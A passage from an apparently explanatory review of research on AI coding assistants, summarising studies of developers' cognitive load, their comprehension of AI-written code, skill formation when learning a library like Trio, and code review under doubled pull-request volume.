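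Schutz and colleagues also argue that students became indifferent to the outcome when the agent made the changes, even on their own projects. They infer this from the students' alpha waves, which stayed nearly balanced between the left and right sides of the forehead when the agent was used. This is weak evidence of indifference, especially because the headset's electrodes sat beside the positions that such research normally uses.

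### Do developers use AI on harder tasks?

The field study at SAP covered more realistic work but with less control over it. In spring 2025, the developers kept a paper diary of their ordinary tasks, rated each task's cognitive load from one to seven and noted whether they had used AI. Brandebusemeyer and colleagues found that tasks with AI scored about one point higher, after adjusting for the type of task and how long it took. Load rose by only 0.007 points for each extra minute, so the difference associated with AI was as large as that for more than two extra hours of work.

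A developer who asks AI about a baffling bug but renames a file by hand will give the AI task a higher score for mental effort, even if AI made the bug easier to solve. The diaries show that developers chose where to use AI. *Developers' Experience with Generative AI Beyond Productivity Assessment*, a companion analysis by Brandebusemeyer, Zunic and colleagues (2026), reports that they used it in 54.6% of development tasks, such as coding, debugging and reviewing, but in only about 8% of meetings, administrative tasks and other activities. Development tasks were also the most demanding kind of work.

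Within development tasks, the gap between work with and without AI shrank to 0.58 points. The two figures are not strictly comparable, because only the one-point estimate adjusts for task length. Even the smaller gap may reflect which tasks developers chose to do with AI, since "development" includes both updating documentation and hunting for an obscure fault. Neither analysis measured how hard each task would have been without AI.

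The developers' choice of when to use AI could also have biased the results in the opposite direction. Before the study, they rated AI most helpful for monotonous work, and if they mainly used it on easy tasks, the diaries would understate the load it adds. The researchers had also encouraged them to use AI for at least one continuous hour a day, so they may sometimes have used it when they normally would not have.

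*Developers' Experience with Generative AI* (Brandebusemeyer, Schimmer and Arnrich, 2025) first reported sessions that offer a better test, because developers could not save Copilot for the hardest jobs. The same developers worked on tasks that the researchers set, including coding, debugging, writing tests and summarising, and half of them did their first set without AI. Developers who used only Copilot's suggestions in the code, or only its chat, rated their workload lower on NASA-TLX than developers without Copilot did. Those who used both reported about as much workload as developers without Copilot.

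Brandebusemeyer and colleagues think switching between the two ways of using Copilot adds effort. But developers chose how to use it, so those who were already struggling may have been more likely to try both. The set tasks were also short exercises, which left out much of the work of fitting new code into a large system.

The lower workload on assigned tasks suggests that developers' choice of tasks explains a good part of the one-point gap in the diaries. Extra checking may explain some of the rest. Developers rated development tasks about equally demanding whether or not they had found AI helpful, so bad answers from AI don't seem to be the main cause. To separate the effect of AI from the difficulty of the work, researchers would have to decide at random, for each real task, whether the developer could use AI.

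### Why overall impressions can be more favourable

The SAP developers who gave AI tasks higher scores had tended to agree before the study that AI reduces mental effort, with an average answer of 3.59 on a scale from one to five. They agreed more strongly, at 4.05, that AI makes their work less strenuous.

In a larger survey, engineers also reported, on average, that AI had eased the mental effort of programming. For *The Impact of AI Coding Assistants on Software Engineering*, Vella and Blincoe (2026) surveyed 158 professional software engineers in October 2024 and 101 in April 2025, with 95 answering both times. They asked how AI had affected the mental effort of development, on a scale from 1 ("much worse") to 5 ("much better"). The average was 3.75 in October and 3.56 in April, both above the neutral score of 3. One engineer described chores such as updating tests as "10x less effort"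 with AI.

Among the engineers who answered both times, 29% rated mental effort less favourably in April and 19% rated it more favourably, but the average decline was small enough to be due to chance. Over the same six months, the share who said AI had worsened at least one of mental effort, concentration or feedback on their work rose from 14% to 27%. Yet 84% said both times that AI made them more productive. The survey included only people who were using AI when they answered, so it excluded anyone who had given it up because it was too tiring. It also took place before agents did as much of the work as they do now.

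Vella and Blincoe use the term "supervisory engineering work" for directing AI, judging its output and correcting its mistakes. By April 2025, 82% of the engineers said they spent less time writing code, but on average they reported only slightly more time reviewing it. Vella and Blincoe suggest that engineers may not count glancing over a suggestion or checking that it fits as reviewing. If so, they could easily remember the hour of typing that AI saved and forget dozens of small checks.

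Memory could also distort overall impressions. Brandebusemeyer and colleagues point out that people asked to sum up a long period give extra weight to striking or recent events. Developers will probably remember an afternoon in which AI cleared a week of dull work more readily than twenty minutes spent correcting prompts. Experienced developers in a trial by the research organisation METR similarly misjudged their speed, believing that AI had made them faster when it had slowed them down.

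But a developer's overall rating can differ from their ratings of single tasks without either being wrong, because only the overall rating compares the work with the same work done without AI. Suppose a developer finds a difficult bug with AI and rates the mental load at five out of seven, when it would have been six without AI. The developer then renames a file by hand and rates that at two. A diary of these ratings will show the task with AI as three points harder, even though the developer correctly believes that AI reduced the effort.

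Ratings also leave out how long the effort lasts. A task that takes one demanding hour with AI may be less tiring than the same task spread over four easier hours without it.

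## How well do developers understand code that AI wrote for them?

People seem to understand code they produced with AI less well than code they wrote themselves, but better than code they have never seen. The gap is widest when they have to recognise their own code from memory and smaller when they look for faults in it. It may disappear when they can see the relevant lines and only have to say what a change would do. Two small studies in which people modified somebody else's codebase found no clear gap on average.

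### Finding faults in code people have just produced

Oertel and colleagues compared code that participants had written themselves, code they had written with AI and code they had not seen before, by planting faults in all three. The 35 participants were students, academic staff and professional developers who knew at least basic Java. The three exercises were to remove the last line break from a piece of text, turn percentages into grades, and calculate invoices for different types of customer. Each participant did one exercise unaided and one with a chatbot, and only read the description of the third. The researchers varied which exercise went with which condition so that an easy exercise would not favour one condition.

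Participants did not know they would have to look for faults later, so they had no special reason to study the code. Both programs they produced had to pass the researchers' tests. The researchers then planted four faults in each program and five in a ready-made solution to the third exercise.

| | Self-written | Written with AI | Unseen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planted faults found | 88.5% | 80% | 66.9% |
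| Average length of the search | 2 min 3 s | 2 min 33 s | 4 min 8 s |
| Estimated time per fault found | 32.5 s | 41.6 s | 87.2 s |
| Share of marked lines that were not faults | 2.4% | 3.4% | 12.7% |

The times per fault come from a statistical model that accounts for differences in participants, exercises and task order. By that measure, people knew their AI-assisted code almost as well as code they wrote themselves. The advantage of self-written code was barely statistically significant, and the data are compatible with it reducing the time per fault by anywhere from almost nothing to nearly 40%.

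The comparison with unseen code probably overstates how familiar participants were with the AI-assisted code. They had spent about 15 minutes solving that exercise with the chatbot, but had only read a description of the exercise behind the unseen code. Knowing the problem therefore helped them find faults, and they could have gained that knowledge without learning much about the code.

Memory explains part of the advantage of self-written code. Participants said they remembered the original line for 59.3% of the faults they found in their own code, compared with 34.3% of those they found in the AI-assisted code. An author who remembers typing "greater than" will notice "less than" without working out what the line does. Oertel and colleagues accept that their test may partly measure recall, but argue that a developer needs both recall and comprehension to work on code.

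Of the 33 participants who rated their understanding of both programs from one to five, 18 gave both the same rating, 12 rated the self-written program higher and three rated the AI-assisted one higher. The 18 weren't necessarily mistaken. The programs were short, and the ratings were high enough to leave little room for a small difference to appear, with 24 people giving the top score to their self-written program and 17 to the AI-assisted one. People who rated their understanding higher tended to find faults faster. In interviews, all the participants agreed that they generally understand generated code less well than their own, and ten admitted that they had checked it only superficially during the experiment.

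### When would the extra searching cancel the time saved?

Participants took an average of 24 minutes 41 seconds to write a program unaided and 14 minutes 31 seconds with the chatbot, a saving of 610 seconds. The later search took 30 seconds longer in the AI-assisted code, so a developer would have to search that code about 20 times to cancel the saving. Few people will search a short grade calculator that often, so using AI is clearly better if time is all that matters.

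Missed faults could greatly change that result. Out of four planted faults, participants found an average of about 3.5 in their own code and 3.2 in the AI-assisted code, so they missed about a third of a fault more in each search of the AI-assisted code. If, for illustration, each missed fault later took somebody half an hour to deal with, the extra misses would add about ten minutes per search, and a single search would be enough to cancel the saving. A missed fault in the shop's payment code might charge customers twice, which could do much more harm than half an hour of lost time.

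The calculation also assumes that every search of the AI-assisted code takes an extra 30 seconds. A developer would presumably learn the code during the first search or two and then find faults in it about as fast as in their own. In that case, the extra time would cancel the saving only after more than 20 searches, or never.

These figures can't be reliably scaled up to a large system, because each exercise required only a single method (a named block of code that does one job), which people could search in a few minutes. In a large system, a developer investigating a failed split payment first has to work out which of a dozen files to read. A developer who doesn't know the code could lose hours, but might also have saved days by having an agent write it.

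Participants also looked for the faults in the same session they produced the code in. Real faults often turn up months later, when even the author may have forgotten much of the code, so the gap could be smaller than in the experiment. It could also be larger, if authors remember why they chose a design long after they forget the individual lines.

### An agent compared with writing the code

Balepur, Baumler and colleagues (2026), in *(Im)Paired Programming*, found a larger gap when an agent did most of the writing. They asked 54 computer science students to build a web game, a variant of noughts and crosses with a five-by-five board and two symbols per turn. Half, chosen at random, had an agent that edited their files directly and summarised its changes. The others had a chatbot that could not see their code and offered only generic snippets of up to five lines, so they had to write or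 adapt the code themselves.

The agent users finished sooner and met more of the requirements. Both groups then answered 12 questions, of four types, about the code they had just submitted. They could no longer see the code, except for short extracts in some of the questions.

| Question | Agent users | Chatbot users |
|---|---|---|
| Which of these names and elements are in your code? | 70% | 79% |
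| Which of these two equivalent extracts is yours? | 59% | 96% |
| What is this extract for? | 63% | 86% |
| What would happen if this extract changed? | 74% | 75% |

Agent users did little better at picking out their own code than the 50% they would have scored by guessing. But both extracts in each pair did the same thing, so a developer could understand the program well and still not remember which version it used. Agent users' lower score on explaining what an extract was for is better evidence of weak understanding, because they had the extract in front of them when they answered.

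The groups did equally well on the questions about changes, which come closest to testing prediction, a part of expert judgement. Balepur and colleagues suggest that these questions may have been too easy, or that agent users understood how the website behaved but not the code behind it. The first explanation isn't very convincing, because both groups got about a quarter of the questions wrong. Perhaps people can often work out the effect of a small change from the lines in front of them, whoever wrote those lines. That would help only reviewers who already know which lines to look at.

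Research on comprehension measures gives another reason not to rely too heavily on the recall questions. Arvan, De Silva and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Code Comprehension Proxies*, asked five professional engineers to rank eight Java methods by how hard they were to understand. They then tested 44 students on the same methods in 14 ways. The time students took to work out a method's output matched the engineers' ranking best. Results on questions about surface features, such as the number of loops, barely matched the ranking or ran opposite to it, and students' own ratings matched it only weakly. The study measured how hard the code was, not how well each person understood it, and it did not test fault-finding. Still, it suggests that knowing what is written in a program can be quite different from knowing what it does.

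Agent users also had more code to remember. Their JavaScript files, which held most of the game's logic, averaged 125 lines, compared with 83 for chatbot users, probably in part because agent users had met more of the requirements. Among agent users, those with shorter files tended to score higher on the questions. This hints that volume itself matters, but the researchers did not assign program lengths, and the agent may have written more code for students who gave it vaguer instructions.

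### Why agent users could still extend their code

After the questions, the students had 20 minutes to add three features to their game using only the limited chatbot: a new way to win by occupying all four corners, coloured symbols and a reset button. The agent users scored slightly higher than the chatbot users, but the difference was too small to distinguish from chance. If weak understanding makes code harder to change, the agent users should have scored lower.

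Balepur and colleagues attribute this to the code each group started with. A student whose game already recognises a completed row can add the four-corner rule fairly easily, but one whose game never ends has to fix that first. To estimate how much this mattered, they used a path model, a statistical method that splits the difference between two groups into parts associated with different measured factors. The extension score was the share of new requirements a student met, so the parts are in percentage points.

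| Part of the difference | Agent users compared with chatbot users |
|---|---|
| Through more accurate starting code | +17.7 |
| Through lower comprehension | −20.4 |
| Not explained by either | +6.5 |
| Total | +3.8 |

On this account, weak understanding made the code harder to extend, but the agent's better code made up for it. If the agent's code had been no better than the students' own, the students who used it would have done worse.

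The model can't prove this, because nobody assigned students at random to understand their code well or badly. Those who understood it may have been better programmers to begin with. The model adjusts for students' scores on an earlier web programming quiz, but 12 multiple-choice questions are a rough measure of ability. Some of the agent users' difficulty may also have come from switching tools, since they had only a five-minute warm-up with the chatbot before the extension task, while the other group had been using it all along.

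The students judged their own understanding fairly well. Those who said they understood their code tended to score higher, and agent users reported understanding theirs less well than chatbot users did. They still preferred the agent, and one of them said, "I didn't have to think at all."

### Changing code that somebody else wrote

The students in that experiment built something new, while professional developers spend much of their time changing existing systems. In *Faster but Not Wiser*, Qiao, Shihab and colleagues (2025) gave 15 graduate students a sports web application of 3,818 lines and asked them to add one feature without GitHub Copilot and then another with it. With Copilot, the time they took on the first part of each feature fell from about 21 minutes to 11, and the average number of tests they passed rose from 4.2 to 7.2 out of 13.

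Students' understanding of the application did not improve with Copilot. They scored 7.86 out of 15 on comprehension questions after working without it and 7.27 after working with it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Eight students scored lower with Copilot and seven higher. Qiao and colleagues always had students work without Copilot first, so they were already familiar with the application when they used it. That should have raised their later scores, although they may also have been tired by then. With only 15 students, the study could have missed a moderate effect in either direction.

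In *Grasping AI Reliance in Program Comprehension and Coding*, Alakmeh, Anderson and colleagues (2026) found a similar average result with a larger codebase of nearly 250 files. They asked 21 students to add user registration to an online shop. Eleven could use ChatGPT, and the other ten could only search the web. Afterwards, the students sketched how the parts of the system fitted together and answered questions about details. The average comprehension score was 0.59 out of 1 with ChatGPT and 0.62 without it.

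These results don't contradict the experiments that found a gap. Oertel and Balepur compared code that people had written with code that AI had written for them. In the other two studies, much of what students had to understand was an application that neither group had written. They had at most a couple of hours to learn it, and found this hard with or without AI. A developer who writes a feature by hand gets to know that feature, but may learn little about the other files in the system.

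Students also varied widely around the average. Alakmeh and colleagues sorted them into three types by how they worked and how much they depended on AI.

| Type of developer | Number | Average comprehension | Finished registration | Then added login without help |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-sufficient: can understand, plan and write the change alone | 3 | 0.73 | 3 | 3 |
| Understanding-gated: understand and plan the change, but may need AI to write it | 10 | 0.76 | 3 | 0 |
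| AI-steered: let AI drive the work | 8 | 0.36 | 4 | 0 |

These differences are less informative than they look. The researchers defined the types partly by the students' comprehension results, including the quality of their sketches, so we would expect the types to differ in comprehension. Three of the eight "AI-steered" students were also in the group without ChatGPT, so using it during the task cannot have caused their low scores. They may have been beginners, or they may have come to depend on AI before the study, but a single session isn't enough to tell which.

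### Working code as evidence of understanding

The table is better evidence that students can finish a task without understanding it, and the reverse. Four of the five AI-steered students who had ChatGPT finished the registration feature, mostly by pasting in ChatGPT's output. Most of the understanding-gated students could explain the system but ran out of time or got stuck on details of the code. One of Qiao's students passed all 13 tests with Copilot but scored 5 out of 15 for comprehension.

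Experienced developers can end up in the same position. In *Beyond the Prompt*, Qiao, Haque and Hundhausen (2026) observed ten professionals using Copilot's agent on an unfamiliar application of about 67,000 lines. One developer's code passed 112 of 136 tests, but the developer scored zero out of 14 for understanding, explaining, "I didn't really look at any files." Another developer's code passed only 31 tests, but that developer scored 10 for understanding. The other eight were either above the middle of the group on both measures or below it on both.

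The four professionals who did well on both measures spent only 1.5% of their sessions looking at source code, but about a quarter watching the agent work. That might mean developers can understand a change by following the agent and trying out the result. However, up to six of the 14 points were for describing how they had approached the task, which they could do without knowing the code in detail. The study also had no group without AI, so it can't show whether they would have understood more by writing the feature themselves.

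Teachers may not be able to tell from a student's working code whether the student understands it. *(Im)Paired Programming* found that students' quiz scores predicted how well they did on the first task with the chatbot but not with the agent, because nearly everyone did well with the agent. The quiz scores still predicted how well students understood the code. *Explain Your Code* (2026) found that, in a university course that examined students on their own programs, marks for explaining the code were unrelated to its quality. Employers and reviewers face the same problem when they infer from a working feature that its developer understands it.

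### Careful and careless ways of using AI

People who engaged more with generated code tended to understand it better. Oertel and colleagues found that participants took longer to find each fault if more of their final program came straight from the chatbot or if they had copied more of the exercise description into their prompts, and searches were especially slow when they had done both. In the sports application, students with above-average comprehension went back to look at the code an average of 10.8 times after writing or inserting some of it, compared with 2.3 times for the rest. Those with lower comprehension spent about three times as large a share of the session reading Copilot's responses, so more time spent reading AI output doesn't by itself indicate better understanding.

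In a study by Balepur and colleagues, students who copied the task's requirements into their prompts averaged 65% on the comprehension questions, while those who turned the requirements into technical instructions averaged 74%. But 25 of the 27 students who used the agent copied requirements at some point, so most of those who wrote technical prompts must have done so too. The six students who asked the agent to explain the code averaged 64%, perhaps because people ask for explanations when they are already confused.

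The difference was larger for reviewing. The six students who sometimes accepted the agent's edits automatically, by just sending the next prompt, averaged 62%. The seven who sometimes accepted edits one file at a time averaged 78%, still below the chatbot group's average of about 84%. The file-by-file group had also done better on the earlier quiz, with 71% against 60%. The pattern persisted when Balepur and colleagues adjusted for quiz scores, but with so few students the adjustment can't rule out a difference in ability.

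In all of these studies, participants chose how to use the AI. A programmer skilled enough to write a technical prompt and make sense of each edited file would probably do well on the questions even after working carelessly. To find out whether careful use itself improves understanding, researchers would have to assign some people at random to use the AI carefully.

### How far the results apply to developers in late 2026

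Most participants were students, and most of the programs were small, but professionals may also have this gap. In the experiment with planted faults, people with more years of professional experience took slightly longer per fault, after adjustment for self-rated programming ability. But professionals who work on the same system for years can fit a generated change into what they already know, which nobody in these studies could do.

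None of the studies varied the amount of generated code while keeping the rest of the work the same. They show what happens when AI writes some or most of a program, but not when it writes ten times as much code. A developer who understands one generated method almost as well as their own may do much worse with 50, because they have less time for each and have to remember how the methods interact.

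The models in these studies were also well behind the best of late 2026. Oertel and colleagues ran Qwen3-32B on their own hardware with its reasoning mode switched off. When they tested it beforehand on the grade calculator exercise, its first attempt was wrong all ten times. Balepur and colleagues used GPT-4.1, and Alakmeh's students had GPT-4o.

Better models could widen or narrow the gap. With weak models, people had to find and correct mistakes, and five of Oertel's participants thought making errors while programming had helped them spot the planted faults later. A developer whose agent gets everything right the first time loses that practice. But Oertel and colleagues point out that a stronger model may write code closer to what developers expect, which would make it easier to understand.

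## What does AI help cost someone learning an unfamiliar technology?

Developers who use AI for their first tasks with an unfamiliar technology can learn less about it than those who work unaided. In other experiments, though, people with AI learned more. The difference seems to depend partly on whether AI replaces or supports the practice people learn from.

### An hour with a new library

*How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026) provides the most direct evidence. Shen and Tamkin asked 52 programmers to complete two tasks with Trio, a Python library that none of them had used. Trio is for asynchronous programming, in which a program does other work while it waits for something slow, such as a reply from a bank. One task was to write a timer that printed every passing second while other code ran, and the other was to fetch records and handle any that were missing.

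Everyone had instructions, examples and web search. A randomly chosen half also had a chat assistant based on GPT-4o that could see their code and write the full solution on request. Both groups had up to 35 minutes and then took a quiz without AI, in which they had to find faults in Trio code, work out what code did and answer questions about the library's concepts. Shen and Tamkin left out questions on writing code because syntax errors are easy to fix with a web search or an AI query.

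| | With AI | Without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Average quiz score | 50% | 67% |
| Average time on the tasks | About 23 min | About 25 min |
| Finished the second task | 26 of 26 | 22 of 26 |
| Median number of errors met | 1 | 3 |

The quiz averages come from a summary by Anthropic, the AI company behind the study. Both the company and the paper call the gap 17%, but a fall from 67% to 50% is 17 percentage points, or a drop of about a quarter. The average difference in marks, 4.15 out of 27, is slightly smaller, at about 15 percentage points. Either way, the effect is fairly large, at about three-quarters of a standard deviation, the usual measure of how widely individual scores vary (d = 0.738, p = 0.01). The two minutes saved could easily be due to chance (p = 0.391).

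The gap was widest on debugging questions and narrowest on reading code. Shen and Tamkin think people without AI got better at debugging because they ran into more errors and had to fix them alone. Some of those errors taught them how Trio works. For example, Python gives a warning when a programmer calls a Trio function but forgets to wait for it to finish, and clearing the warning means learning why the wait matters. The results fit this explanation, but people with AI also spent less time writing code, and the experiment doesn't separate the two possible causes.

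The quiz came minutes after the tasks, so we can't tell from it how long the gap lasts. In *Your Programming Students' Cognition with ChatGPT*, Bergh, Vassar and colleagues (2026) had 55 computer science students solve three exercises in the language C, with either ChatGPT or ordinary web search, then tested their recall immediately and again after 48 hours. Those with ChatGPT wrote better code, scoring 89% against 69%, but remembered less. They scored 41% against 53% on the first recall test and 39% against 52% on the second, so the gap did not close over two days. However, some of the questions were about details of the students' own solutions, which they could forget without knowing any less C.

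### Six ways of using the assistant

Shen and Tamkin watched screen recordings of the programmers with AI and sorted them by how they had used it.

| Use of the assistant | People | Average quiz score | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write code, then asked questions to understand the code | 2 | 86% | 24 min |
| Asked for code and explanations together | 3 | 68% | 24 min |
| Asked only conceptual questions | 7 | 65% | 22 min |
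| Had it write all the code | 4 | 39% | 19.5 min |
| Began with questions, then handed over all the coding | 4 | 35% | 22 min |
| Repeatedly had it debug or check their code | 4 | 24% | 31 min |

Shen and Tamkin randomly assigned who had the AI assistant, so the 17-point gap between the two groups is causal. They didn't assign the six patterns of use, which may partly reflect what participants already understood. A programmer who already understands asynchronous code may need only a couple of conceptual answers, while one who is lost may paste in error after error. The four people at 24% might have scored badly without AI too.

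Differences in ability can't fully explain the AI group's lower average, since sorting people into stronger and weaker users doesn't lower a group's average. Access to AI must have reduced some people's scores, but we can't tell whose from the table. The twelve people in the top three rows averaged about 69%, much the same as people without AI. Asking for explanations may have protected them, so that only the delegators (those who asked AI to produce the solution) learned less. Or the twelve may have been stronger programmers who would have scored 80% without AI, in which case they also learned less.

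Learners who retyped the assistant's code scored about the same on the quiz as those who pasted it, so if effort protects learning, it must be effort spent understanding the ideas.

### When AI access improved learning

In *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, Contractor and Reyes (2026) found that access to AI while learning raised students' scores on later tests without it. They gave 211 undergraduates up to 35 minutes to learn about blockchain, carbon capture or gene editing and write an essay on it. About half, chosen at random, could use AI. On a test straight afterwards, those students scored an average of 7.2 points (0.28 standard deviations) higher than the others, who averaged 56.3%. A week later they were still 3.9 points (0.21 standard deviations) ahead, though chance could more easily explain this smaller lead (p = 0.068).

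Cheating may account for part of the gain on the immediate test. Students with AI access cheated more often on that test, and excluding everyone who admitted it reduces the gain to 0.15 standard deviations. Neither the proctors nor the students reported any cheating on the later test, so cheating is less likely to have affected its result, though that result is less precise.

Contractor and Reyes also found a gain when they pooled 14 other experiments that gave learners AI and then tested them without it. The average gain was 0.19 standard deviations. They note that many studies in this field use specially adapted AI tutors, so the average is weaker evidence about ordinary chatbots. Still, most of these experiments count against citing the Trio experiment as proof that AI harms learning in general.

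AI may have helped the essay writers and hurt the programmers because it replaced different activities. With AI, the essay writers spent about the same total time, but less of it writing and more of it reading and searching. Their tests covered facts and mechanisms, which people can learn by reading. The Trio quiz tested finding faults, which the programmers without AI had just been practising. Shen and Tamkin had also told their participants to work as fast as they could. These explanations are guesses, since the two experiments differ in many ways, but they suggest that how much AI harms learning depends on which part of the work a person would have learned from.

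### Losing the assistant without warning

*AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) reports three trials with 1,222 people recruited online. Participants worked through fraction problems or reading questions. Some had a GPT-5 assistant that already held the answers, so they could type "answer?" and copy the result. The researchers then removed the assistant and gave everyone three more questions to do unaided.

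| Trial | Solved after using AI | Solved with no AI at any point |
|---|---|---|
| Fractions, first trial | 57% | 74% |
| Fractions, second trial | 71% | 77% |
| Reading | 76% | 89% |

The first trial probably overestimates the harm. Liu and colleagues excluded people who solved fewer than three of the practice problems, but weak participants who had AI could qualify by copying its answers. Of the 49 people excluded, 43 came from the group without AI. In the second trial, they screened people before anyone had AI, and the difference between the groups shrank to 0.20 standard deviations but was still statistically significant.

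The harm in the second trial was concentrated among the 61% of AI participants who said they had mainly asked for answers. They solved 65% of the final fractions problems, compared with 76% for those who had asked for hints or clarification and 77% for the group without AI. But participants who said they ignored the assistant solved 89%. Ignoring an assistant shouldn't teach people more than not having one, so these participants were presumably more able or more motivated from the start, even though a short test beforehand had found no significant difference between the groups. Differences in ability or motivation may also partly explain why those who asked for answers did poorly.

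Liu and colleagues' participants also had little new to learn, since most adults were taught fractions at school. The trials mainly show how readily people use an existing skill after 10 to 15 minutes of AI help. In the first fractions trial and the reading trial, those who had used AI skipped significantly more of the final questions. A developer might also give up sooner on a bug, but these participants could skip questions without losing pay.

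### Does explanation help and delegation hurt?

The three studies would be consistent if people learn when they ask AI to explain things but not when they ask it to do the work. Contractor and Reyes found that students who used AI to work with them, mostly by having it explain things, kept a lead of 0.24 standard deviations a week later. Those who had AI do the work ended up 0.24 below the students without access. But the second group had only about six students, far too few for a reliable estimate, and they too had chosen how to use AI.

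To test the idea properly, researchers have to influence how people use AI. In *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation*, Fan (2026) describes a trial by Hamsa Bastani and colleagues with about a thousand high-school students learning mathematics. Students with ordinary GPT-4 did 48% better on practice problems than students without AI, but 17% worse on a later exam taken without AI. Students whose version gave hints instead of solutions did 127% better on the practice problems and showed no detectable loss on the exam.

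Contractor and Reyes compare this trial with five others that steered some learners towards a more active use of the same AI. Later test scores rose in four of the six trials, by 0.13 to 0.78 standard deviations. In the fifth, a tutor that guided students step by step taught them no more than ChatGPT did. In the sixth, written advice led students to paste in fewer questions but didn't improve their exam results.

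The idea is mostly right, with two qualifications. First, the gains are relative to people who used the AI more freely, and in the mathematics trial the hints only removed a loss. Second, Fan points out that researchers can assign a tool but can't control how people think while using it. Someone can read hints passively, or check a complete answer line by line.

Asking for an explanation isn't enough by itself. In the Trio experiment, 21 of the 25 people whose recordings Shen and Tamkin could analyse asked for at least one, including some who later had the AI do all the coding. Making learners do more of the work doesn't always help either. Fan cites a trial in which students who received only prompts to reflect were less likely to revise their work than students who received direct feedback. Beginners may not know enough to act on a prompt. Similarly, they can learn more from a worked solution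 than from struggling with a problem.

### Evidence from competitive programmers

Hour-long experiments can't show what happens over years of practice. In *When the Scaffold Stays On*, Yao (2026) followed 10,419 users from 2018 to 2025 on Codeforces, a website where programmers practise on puzzles and compete for a rating. The site doesn't record who used AI, so Yao looked for a pattern that AI use might leave in their practice: more problems solved at the first attempt, fewer attempts per problem and fewer quick retries after a failure.

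Among users with no link to two elite contests that forbid AI, those with a stronger pattern improved less after the release of ChatGPT. Users whose pattern was one standard deviation stronger gained about 18 fewer rating points, while the average gain for all users was about 300. Among users who had reached the elite contests, the association was not significant. Among university finalists who had started competing since AI coding tools arrived, a larger shift towards the pattern was associated with slightly better results without AI. Their teams solved an average of 4.8 problems, and the larger shift was associated with about 0.16 more.

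In Yao's interpretation, people who let AI replace their practice fail the qualifying rounds, while those who get through use it to practise better. That would support the contrast between delegating work to AI and asking it for explanations, but the evidence is thin. The change in practice habits does not coincide with the release of the AI tools. It is also absent on the easiest problems, where AI would be most likely to produce a correct first attempt. When the analysis includes less active users, the pattern is associated with smaller rating gains among elite contestants too. The study is useful mainly because it covers years of real practice, and it suggests that any effect on ratings is small.

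### Does unaided skill matter if AI is always there?

A developer who always has AI might reasonably not care about a quiz taken without it. Everyone with the assistant finished the second Trio task, while four people without it ran out of time. If the developer has a much better assistant than GPT-4o for the next Trio task, the quiz score may be a poor predictor of how well they will do. People can also learn from AI on the job. Yao cites a study of call-centre workers who, during outages of their AI assistant, still handled chats faster than they had before they ever used it.

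But developers also need to know a technology to supervise an AI that uses it, and Shen and Tamkin chose their questions with this in mind. Suppose an agent uses Trio to charge both cards in the online shop at the same time. By default, when one task in a group fails, Trio cancels the others, but a cancelled request may already have reached the bank. A developer who doesn't know this may never think to ask what happens to the customer's money, even if the assistant could have answered well.

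None of these experiments measured how much the lower unaided quiz score matters. To find out, researchers would have to teach two groups a library, one with AI and one without, and later give both an assistant and faulty generated code. If the group that learned with AI let more faults through, its lower score would clearly matter. If both groups caught the same number, the score would matter mainly during outages or on problems that AI handles badly. Until someone runs that test, the quiz result is a reason to worry about developers who approve code that customers rely on, but much less about someone writing a single-use script.

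### Do experienced developers lose as much?

Anthropic describes the participants in the Trio experiment as mostly junior, yet more than half had at least seven years of coding experience. Both can be true if many of those years were spent at university or on hobby projects. Participants without AI scored higher on average at every level of experience. The gap appeared even though 38 of the 52 participants had used asyncio, another Python library for asynchronous programming, and so already knew some of the general concepts. The experiment was too small to show whether the gap was narrower for more experienced participants.

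Fan argues that experience is relative to the subject, so a professional with a new library counts as a learner. That seems right for the details of Trio, but an expert who delegates the first task to AI probably misses less that would be useful outside Trio. Someone who has dealt with cancelled payments in another system will suspect the same problem in Trio and can ask AI about it. A junior who delegates the task may miss a first encounter with an idea that applies to dozens of libraries.

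Yao describes an experiment by Autor and colleagues that gives this some support. Practising patent lawyers drafted better with AI over three months, but in a later task without it, only senior lawyers outperformed colleagues who had never had the tool. Junior lawyers gained nothing on average, but more of their scores were either poor or good. Some may have learned from the AI while others let it do the work.

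Prior knowledge may not protect people completely. In the web-game experiment by Balepur and colleagues, students who knew more about web programming were better at extending their game if they had built it with the limited chatbot, but not if they had used the agent. Experts can also lose skills they already have. Yao cites a study of doctors who examine the bowel for precancerous growths. After their clinics introduced AI, the doctors found such growths in 22.4% of the examinations they did without it, down from 28.4% before. The study was observational, so something else may have caused the fall, but Bainbridge's account of lost practice would predict it. The hour-long experiment with Trio was too short to reveal this kind of loss.

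## What happens to code review when AI multiplies the output?

When developers start producing far more code, human review can become much less thorough. The best evidence comes from *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026), which followed 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests at a single company from January 2024 to April 2026. By the end, each reviewer was handling about twice as many pull requests as before, and people left written comments on a much smaller share of them.

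### One company's attempt to double its output

The company has several hundred engineers and makes customer-support software for other businesses. In June 2025, its chief technology officer emailed the engineers a goal of using AI to double their productivity within twelve months, measured by merged pull requests per engineer per month. They could use commercial AI coding tools with no spending limit. The average active developer opened 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026.

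A simple before-and-after comparison can't show how much of that rise came from AI, because the pressure to hit the target was rising too. He and his colleagues therefore used staggered difference-in-differences. Suppose a developer starts using AI in September and then opens 30% more pull requests a month. Over the same months, coworkers whose AI use did not change open 10% more, perhaps because they are chasing the same target. The researchers would attribute to AI only the increase beyond that of the coworkers, about 18% (1.3 divided by 1.1). The method is called "staggered" because developers started using AI in different months, so the researchers lined up the records by each developer's first month of use.

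The main estimate is that AI raised a developer's output by about 46% at the level of use in April 2026. This assumes that, without AI, the developer's output would have grown at the same rate as colleagues' output. The assumption is plausible, since developers' output was flat before they took up AI and everyone faced the same target. But nobody assigned the tools at random, and a developer might start working longer hours in the same month as trying AI. Extra working days explained at most a fifth of the gain. Other versions of the analysis put the average effect since adoption between 14% and 42%, and in the two strictest versions the effect was not statistically significant.

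That uncertainty matters less for reviewers, who had to deal with the extra pull requests whatever had caused them.

### Where the extra reviews went

The number of pull requests at the company grew to 3.1 times its early-2025 level, while the number of reviewers grew to only 1.5 times. Pull requests per reviewer roughly doubled. The median pull request also grew from 35 lines to 61, so the amount of code per reviewer probably rose even more.

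The share of pull requests with any human review fell from 89% to 68%. AI review made up for much of this decline, rising from about 19% of pull requests to about 84%. The last column of the table combines these shares with the growth in volume, counting 310 pull requests after the change for every 100 before it.

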